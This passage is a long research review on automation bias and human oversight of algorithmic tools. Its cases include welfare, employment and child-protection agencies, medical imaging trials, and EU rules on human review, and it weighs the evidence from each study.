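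Allegheny may not be typical either. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 American counties. After agencies adopted risk tools, confirmed findings of maltreatment fell by around 1% overall. They fell among Black and Hispanic children but rose among poorer children and those at high risk. There was no fall in later confirmed maltreatment. The effects varied between counties.

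### What workers say they do

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched Allegheny staff at work and interviewed them. After five years with the tool, many still saw it as a missed opportunity to complement their own abilities. How far they relied on it depended on what they knew about a family beyond the data, what they believed the tool could do, pressure from the organisation, and whether what it predicted matched their own aim. A screener has to judge whether a child is safe now, while the tool predicts foster care over the next two years. Stapleton and colleagues argue that judging staff by the tool's target measures them against a goal they are not pursuing.

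Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline workers who used three different tools at four sites. Most described combining the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and simply deferring to it was rare. Five things seemed to affect how workers responded: whether they understood the tool, how they regarded human judgement, whether they saw value in the tool, whether they had a chance to modify it, and whether it did what they expected.

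Deference may be more common than professionals' accounts suggest, because people whose judgement has shifted towards a score may not know it. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment, analysts usually chose what the agent favoured, but only 15% mentioned it when explaining their choices. Professionals also have a reason to say they exercise judgement, since that is their job, and they probably remember dramatic disagreements better than routine agreements.

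Records can also overstate a tool's influence. A screener who decides to investigate and then gets a high score of 19 looks like someone who followed the tool. An interviewer could find out that the decision came first.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high or low scores and disregarded those in the middle. They did not object to algorithms on principle, but when a score conflicted with their decision, they seldom changed the decision. They explained the difference by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on the past or lacked context.

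This supports Snow's finding that deference is rare, and it fits the Colorado trial, in which teams with a score did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Allegheny's staff shifted their decisions further towards their tool's scores, perhaps because the highest scores came with a default that took extra effort to override. Transcripts can also miss a score's influence, since caseworkers may not mention it.

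### Jobseekers in three groups

Employment agencies use profiling to decide how much help each jobseeker gets. In 2014, Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles based on a computerised questionnaire. Each profile gave access to different kinds of help, and people in the third could get very little. Counsellors could change a person's profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that counsellors changed it in only 0.58% of cases.

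In Allegheny, staff closed about a third of the flagged reports even though this required a supervisor's approval. This rate isn't directly comparable with the Polish one, which includes all the profiles that counsellors had no reason to question. But the Polish rate is so low that the right to change a profile can't have made much difference to most jobseekers. To explain why counsellors rarely used it, Panoptykon's researchers pointed to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. These explanations imply different remedies, since more time would help counsellors who have doubts but can't look into them, but wouldn't help those who have no doubts because they believe the computer is objective.

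The Polish rate might also understate counsellors' influence, because the official count includes only profiles changed after the computer produced them. Counsellors asked the questions and entered the answers, so they could also affect a profile before then. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set out the profiling criteria in a statute.

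Austria planned a similar system, described in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020). Its model estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work. People with at least a 66% chance of three months' employment within the next seven months went into the high group, and those with less than a 25% chance of six months' employment within two years went into the low group. The agency intended its more expensive support mainly for the people in between. Being a woman lowered the estimate, as did having caring responsibilities, which the model counted only for women.

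The Austrian agency presented the counsellor's final say as a safeguard. Allhutter and colleagues doubted that it would work in an organisation that wanted the tool to make counselling more efficient. If the tool saves time by shortening meetings, counsellors have less chance to learn the facts that would justify an override. The data protection authority stopped the planned launch in 2020. In 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back to a lower court, because the law on automated decisions could apply if the computed chances largely determined what counsellors did. Whether a system counts as advice can therefore depend on how people use it, and an override rate like Poland's would be relevant evidence.

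Rules about when officials must justify their decisions can also push them towards agreement. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 describe a British Home Office tool that recommends immigration cases for enforcement action. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. Written reasons for rejections help an agency find out where its tool fails. If the agency also asked for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, it would still find this out, and agreement would not be the easier choice in every case.

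### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for officials to check by hand. The model gave each application a score and treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials who received a high-scoring application got no information about why it had scored high.

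Officials then asked parents for evidence. If a document was missing, or a parent could not prove that she had paid her share of the childcare costs, officials could stop the benefit and reclaim everything paid for the year, which often came to tens of thousands of euros. They also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. Families lost their savings and sometimes their homes.

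In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In December that year, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a few weeks later.

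The case shows that manually checking every flagged file is not enough to protect people. It also suggests how such a check can fail. An official who doesn't know why a file was flagged can't test the reason, so she looks for anything wrong. Many honest families are missing a receipt, and under a strict rule this seems to confirm the suspicion, so the review can make a poor model look accurate.

A single case can't show how often human review fails, or how much of the harm came from the algorithm. Many families came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childcare agency, and the risk model played no part. The repayment rule would also have ruined families picked at random, though random selection would not have singled out foreign nationals. To measure the model's effect on officials, the tax authority would have had to mix randomly chosen files with the flagged ones,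 without telling officials which were which, and compare the decisions.

Amsterdam later tested a model for welfare applications. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that the city adjusted the model because an early version wrongly flagged too many foreign nationals. In a live pilot, the adjusted model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it. The city found this problem before the model became part of routine decisions, whereas the tax authority used its model for years.

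### Language models in casework

The tools above give a caseworker a score to compare with the file. A language model can summarise the file itself, which makes the model's errors harder to notice. If a summary leaves out a fall or a threat, a caseworker who reads only the summary has no contrary evidence in front of her. Skitka's experiments suggest that people make the most mistakes in this situation.

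*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested such summaries using the real case notes of 617 older people in England. The models summarised each person's notes twice, with only the gender changed. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Both models date from 2024, so the result may not apply to newer ones. Still, it shows that two agencies could buy similar products and get different biases, and that an agency can test for this cheaply on its own notes.

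The study did not measure whether caseworkers would notice the difference or give women less care because of it. Design research can show what staff would find useful, but it can't measure these effects either. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), for example, reports a design study with practitioners, run by researchers who had worked closely with one agency for 18 months. A better test would be to give some caseworkers the summary and others the full notes, then compare the care they recommend.

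## Tests of ways to improve decisions made with advice

Skitka concluded that people obey wrong instructions because they don't look for contrary evidence. An agency could try to get people to look for it by changing when the advice appears, what comes with it, or what they gain from being right. Researchers have tested all of these changes, mostly on crowdworkers doing small tasks. Several make people follow bad advice less often, but it is harder to do this without also making them reject good advice.

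### Deciding first, or waiting

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a requirement to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

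Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's advice on 199 American crowdworkers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them, but in a quarter of the photographs it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. In the first design, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. In the comparison designs, participants either had no AI or saw the suggestion and explanation immediately.

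| Participants who chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Photographs where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With forcing, participants followed wrong advice 48% of the time, down from 64%. But their overall accuracy hardly changed, so lower accuracy when the AI was right must have offset most of the gain. A rough calculation from the table suggests that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and participants had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered their overall accuracy by about four percentage points. An office with a very accurate tool could therefore make its decisions less accurate by requiring staff to pause over every case.

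The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting. Participants found these designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others, but this depends on the measure. Both groups improved about equally at spotting the right ingredient, but only the people who enjoy hard thinking improved significantly at also finding the best replacement.

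Forcing interventions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric violence risk. The results may differ because people can look again at a photograph of a meal and see the rice that the AI missed, but they can't see a person's risk of violence in the same way.

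*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a 2026 simulation study, tests the effect of making a provisional assessment before seeing an algorithm's recommendation in welfare offices. Four open-source language models reviewed claims, while equations tracked attention and trust. The models corrected errors in routine cases less often when they saw the recommendation first, by 17 to 43 percentage points.

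The simulation models a workflow and provides no evidence about how officials behave. Language models don't get tired or worry about a supervisor's reaction, and the researchers chose the equations for attention and trust. The simulation's 16,070 decisions come from only four models, so the large number adds little evidence. The researchers present the results as hypotheses for experiments with people. An office could test the main hypothesis by randomising whether the case file or the recommendation opens first.

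### Explanations and confidence

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations add anything to a statement of how confident the AI is. Crowdworkers, about 100 in each condition, judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They learned after each answer whether it was right, and earned more for accuracy.

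On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone. When the AI also highlighted phrases to explain its answer, they were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly change accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when one of the researchers wrote them by hand. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They seem to have made the AI's answer more persuasive whether or not it was correct.

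Bansal and colleagues also tried giving participants arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure. Participants agreed with the AI less often in those cases but were no more accurate, because some of the advice they rejected was right.

Explanations can help when they make advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A caseworker can quickly check an explanation that mentions three earlier reports about a family, but not one that lists the weights of several hundred facts.

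The value of showing confidence is less certain than the 89% suggests, because no group in the experiment saw the AI's advice without its confidence. The AI's confidence was still informative, since the AI got one wrong of the 25 beer reviews on which it was most confident and seven wrong of the other 25. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a confidence statement to the explanation made no significant difference.

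### Two scores for the same applicant

Equally accurate models might give the same person different scores, and even a well-measured confidence figure can fail to reflect this kind of uncertainty. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment on whether such differences affect real decisions.

One study covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had made standardised tests optional, and it gave admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 to help them decide which files needed attention. The researchers built two models that predicted admission from the same kinds of facts, one trained on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but their scores differed for 73.2% of applicants, with an average gap of about two points. The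 researchers randomised which score the officers saw.

Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21). The researchers conclude that which score the officers saw made little difference to their decisions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. Because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, an effect at the upper end would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The effect did not grow consistently with the gap between the scores, which is some evidence against a real effect of that size.

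The officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have used them but not cared about a difference of two points. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because every application came with a score. The university also presented the scores as a rough guide, without a recommendation or a cutoff, which may have limited their influence. Since officers never saw both scores, we don't know whether showing them the disagreement would improve their decisions.

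### Feedback on outcomes

Learning when to trust an algorithm is hard without finding out whether its advice was right. In a study first released in December 2025, Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first synthesis. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The table compares, in standard deviations, how well people did with AI and how well the person or the AI did alone, whichever was better.

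| Experiments included | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

The researchers suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback whether the AI is reliable. That is plausible, but none of the experiments randomised feedback, so the table can't show that it caused the gains. Experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways that helped people. Bansal and colleagues, for example, gave feedback after every answer, but they also used an AI about as accurate as their participants, showed its confidence, and paid bonuses that nobody could earn by copying it. Any of these could have contributed to the synergy they found.

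Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis while adjusting for other features of the experiments, one at a time, and feedback remained associated with better results. These adjustments can't correct for features that nobody recorded. The evidence on feedback includes 98 separate comparisons, but they come from only ten papers. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. An earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did this and detected no difference, but the experiment was small.

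Feedback is also harder to give in a court than in an experiment, because a court sees how defendants behave on release only if a judge releases them (the "selective labels" problem). Feedback on released defendants alone could make judges harsher without making them more accurate. A court could instead show each judge how similar defendants behaved when other judges released them.

### Paying people to be right

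Sometimes it is best to decline to answer a hard question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI advice affects people's willingness to do so. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline. Some had access to advice from a language model that the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

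In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also randomised payment. Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Each cell shows the share of questions that people declined, then the share they got right.

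| Study | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | 17%, 28% | 21%, 33% | 1%, 10% | 2%, 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | 32%, 28% | 41%, 27% | 2%, 11% | 8%, 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | 35%, 27% | 39%, 27% | 1%, 7% | 7%, 14% |

Payment helped people with AI get more answers right, and in the last two studies it also made them decline more often. In Studies 2 and 3, where participants chose whether to ask the AI, payment made them ask less often. But even when paid, people with AI did much worse than people without it.

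Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, so answering was sensible given what they believed, but they were wrong to believe the AI. A rough calculation from the table suggests that, because of the AI's wrong answers, paid participants in Study 3 lost about 6 cents per question with AI, compared with half a cent without it. Payment gave participants a reason to be careful but no information about how unreliable the AI was.

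The result also depends on the AI being almost always wrong. Stronger models often got most of these questions right, and people with a reliable AI should decline less often. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually correct. In a welfare office, declining to answer might mean asking for another document or referring the file to a colleague. A language model that always offers an answer could make officials less likely to do either, but results from film questions are weak evidence that it would.

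Other evidence on incentives is mixed. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their overreliance on an automated aid. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues detected no effect of paying people for accuracy, again with small groups.

### Advice only in some cases

If people can't tell good advice from bad, an office could show them advice only where it is likely to be good. On the beer reviews, for example, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 where it was most confident and 18 of the other 25. If people followed the AI on the first 25 and judged the rest themselves with their usual accuracy of 82%, they would get 89% of all the reviews right, more than they or the AI would alone. This estimate is probably optimistic, because reviews that confuse the AI may also confuse people.

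Letting people choose when to see advice seems to work less well. In Study 3, unpaid participants asked the AI for help on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, and they declined to answer about as rarely as those in Study 4, who saw its advice automatically. A rule for when to show advice requires good evidence about where the algorithm does well, and selective labels make that evidence hard to get. The gain from such a rule may also be small, as Ben-Michael and colleagues found when they looked for one in Dane County.

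### What European law requires of reviewers

European law relies heavily on human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation limits solely automated decisions, and *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that 2018 guidance on the article requires the reviewer's involvement to be meaningful. Reviewers must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information.

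The guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Poland's 0.58% override rate would look suspicious by this standard. But an office could raise its override rate by overriding the algorithm at random, which would make its decisions worse.

The European Union's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, as *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, explains. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Providers must supply the systems in a way that lets reviewers understand their limits, monitor them and "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

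Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this puts too much of the responsibility on providers, because automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. A software company that adds an on-screen warning still can't give a caseworker more time for each file. Awareness of the bias may not help much either. Green cites evidence that it persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

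The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the AI Act to postpone them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the amendments, organisations also no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI well enough, but only to take measures to support this.

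Both laws mainly concern separate decisions that a person can review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people end up rubber-stamping decisions when they have too many to approve, and that nobody can approve each step an AI agent takes in a long task. It recommends reserving approval of individual decisions for high-value cases and cases involving vulnerable people.

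### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies let agencies use risky algorithms on the assumption that a person will catch the mistakes, although most evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight reassures the public about tools that agencies should have improved or rejected.

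Part of the problem is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its errors. Green points out that judging a prediction can be harder than making one. In a 2016 case he discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could use a risk tool to inform sentences but not to determine them. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the tool, but there is no reason to use a tool that may never change a decision.

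Oversight can also shift blame to the wrong people. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the leaders who chose such a tool should be accountable for it. He proposes that agencies justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

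Newer evidence partly supports Green. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than the algorithm they could override. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) in which people were less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations. But the Colorado teams seem to have done better than their algorithm would have alone, and Allegheny staff caught some faulty scores. The general claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too strong. Green's demand for evidence is more convincing, because offices vary so much in how well they oversee algorithms.

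### What review can do besides raising accuracy

The best reply to Green is that human review has other purposes, such as catching rare, obvious and serious errors. Suppose an algorithm decides 950 of 1,000 benefit claims correctly. Reviewers catch five errors that would have left families without their income because the system confused them with someone else, but they also wrongly overturn ten correct decisions, each of which leads to a small overpayment. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94.5%, yet the office would have good reason to keep the reviewers.

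Human review can also help people challenge decisions. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the central question is whether the person affected can understand, question and change the decision, not only whether the official judges well. *AllotNet* proposes letting a system queue cases for human review but not reject anyone by itself. Applicants then have someone to ask for reasons, and a court or ombudsman can hold an official responsible for the decision.

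These gains depend on working conditions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses a benefits tool called Avola, whose public register entry emphasises that caseworkers make the final decision. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry doesn't show whether caseworkers have time to disagree, or whether they must justify each disagreement to quality assurance staff. If they can't easily disagree, someone could lose a benefit because of an error as simple as an out-of-date record. Green adds that a right to request human review helps only people who know about it and can use it, and that this help often comes after the harm has happened.

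Catching obvious errors and hearing applicants' challenges are good reasons to keep human reviewers, but human review doesn't justify using a poor algorithm. Agencies can test whether reviewers serve these purposes. An office could put invented files with obvious errors into reviewers' queues and count how many errors they catch. It could also record how often an applicant's challenge leads a reviewer to change the decision, and how long that takes.

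## Experiments and trials with doctors

Most tests of remedies have used crowdworkers, but medical researchers usually recruit doctors. Their studies differ mainly in where the cases come from. Some use *vignettes*, which are written cases, and others use images from past patients. A few follow current patients, and in some of these studies the advice can affect the patients' care.

### Radiologists, an AI and the patient's history

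Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The AI had only the X-ray, so the history was private information in the sense used earlier.

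For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of several conditions and said whether each needed treatment or follow-up. Some read the same X-rays both with and without the AI, and about half of these radiologists had at least two weeks between readings. The researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

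The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and the best statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to them but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

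The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed the performance of those who had been rightly confident that nothing was wrong. About 48% of the radiologists improved with it.

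### Two mistakes in using the prediction

It is strange that extra information should make anyone worse. Someone who knew exactly how much a vague prediction was worth could simply give it little weight. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they changed their minds:

$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b \cdot \log(\text{strength of AI's evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{odds without AI})$$

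The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is for a patient with the condition than for one without it. A perfect reasoner would give full weight to both this evidence and their own reading, so $b = d = 1$. The researchers estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of $b = 0.26$ and their own reading a weight of $d = 0.88$. If a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 50% and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by ten, the chance should rise to 91%, but with these weights it rises to only 65%.

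Radiologists also treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have already seen, a mistake called correlation neglect, and this is why the AI made some readings worse. Underweighting the prediction can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still gets closer to the correct reading.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition (these numbers are invented) and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that suggests disease. But the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the same X-ray and put the chance at 50%. If the AI usually gives about 60% for a shadow like that, then 30% is surprisingly low and should reassure the radiologist. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence will instead become more worried, going from 50% to 59% with the estimated weight.

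The radiologists' answers fit this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities with the AI than without it, whereas a perfect reasoner would have reported lower ones. A model with underweighting alone predicts the wrong direction here too.

The researchers did not register this model in advance, and it assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything relevant they saw in the image. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gives the finding of underweighting some support, because participants in its separate experiment on how people learn from AI recommendations showed the same tendency.

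Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues would give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than both. That conclusion depends on the particular AI and on how the radiologists used it. The AI in the experiment, CheXpert, dates from 2019, and a better one would give fewer of the vague predictions that worsened the radiologists' assessments. The radiologists saw 50 example predictions beforehand but got no feedback during the experiment.

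### What a 7% rate of automation bias means

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what share of the cells were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images from existing research datasets. The experts first worked alone. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

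With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the paper also reports a 7% rate of automation bias, a figure that is easy to misread.

The researchers called an estimate correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or 7%, the AI was wrong and the expert, who had been correct alone, was wrong too.

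The 560 cases include all those in which the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was wrong, so the 7% is not the share of wrong advice that experts followed. If, for example, 100 of the cases had combined a correct first estimate with wrong advice, the experts would have followed the wrong advice in 38% of them.

The AI also corrected an expert's wrong answer in 29 cases. By the 25% test, experts who switched to the AI's side lost nine more correct answers than they gained, even though their estimates got closer to the truth on average. Both can happen because a small change near the threshold can reverse an answer, while a large change far from it may not. A laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample is suitable for sequencing should care more about the net loss of correct answers than about the average improvement in the estimates.

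Some of the 38 errors may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice give somewhat different answers, and an expert who said 27% the first time could easily say 23% the second. No group repeated the task without the AI, so it is unclear how often this happened or whether part of the overall improvement came from practice.

Time pressure did not change the rate, which was 19 in 280 with and without the countdown, but it slightly increased the AI's influence on the estimates. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

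### Radiologists and a tool in daily use

Both experiments used past images, and the participants had little time to get used to the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The data cover more than 100,000 scans read during actual patient care.

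At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms that the AI flagged, but by the second year this had fallen to 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others rejected almost none.

The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned the AI was usually right, or that they checked less carefully. Agreement rates can't show which. Radiologists also overrode the AI in the opposite direction, by diagnosing embolisms it had not found. In 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days of these diagnoses, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no embolism. Many of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment can also clear a real clot, and the patients doctors chose to scan again may not be typical.

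### Breast screening with fewer readings

Breast screening programmes have had better results by using AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists saw the score and, for the riskier mammograms, marks on suspicious areas. They still decided whom to call back.

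Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back without having cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
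| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists with the AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have made the woman ill. The rate of interval cancers is a better test, since these include cancers that the screening missed. It was 12% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This shows that the new procedure was not appreciably worse at preventing interval cancers, which is what the trial was designed to test, but not whether it was better.

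The trial compared two complete procedures, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the marks on the images and how much from giving the riskiest mammograms more attention. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows augmentation but can't show synergy.

Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 463,094 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram and could choose whether to use AI software. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and did not call back a larger share of women. The researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, but radiologists' choices about when to use the software could still have affected the result.

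One feature of the German software resembles the designs that make people decide first. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, an alert showed the radiologist where to look. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A radiologist can check such an alert quickly by looking at one spot on an image.

### Explanations and a biased model

A highlighted area on an image is also the usual way to explain an AI's diagnosis. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether such explanations keep a biased model from misleading clinicians. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

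Some of the AI's predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. Half of the clinicians also saw which part of the X-ray the model had based its prediction on. With a biased model, this could be an area irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could notice that something was wrong.

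| | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Normal model, with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant. The study could have missed a moderate benefit, but explanations clearly didn't solve the problem. One reason may be that two thirds of the clinicians did not know AI models could be systematically biased, so they had little reason to read an explanation as a warning.

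Written explanations can also do harm. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Practising doctors may be less vulnerable because they have more knowledge to check an explanation against.

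### Patients who contradicted the label

Even without an explanation, a doctor might learn that an AI is wrong by seeing what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. The patients, disease and treatment were fictional.

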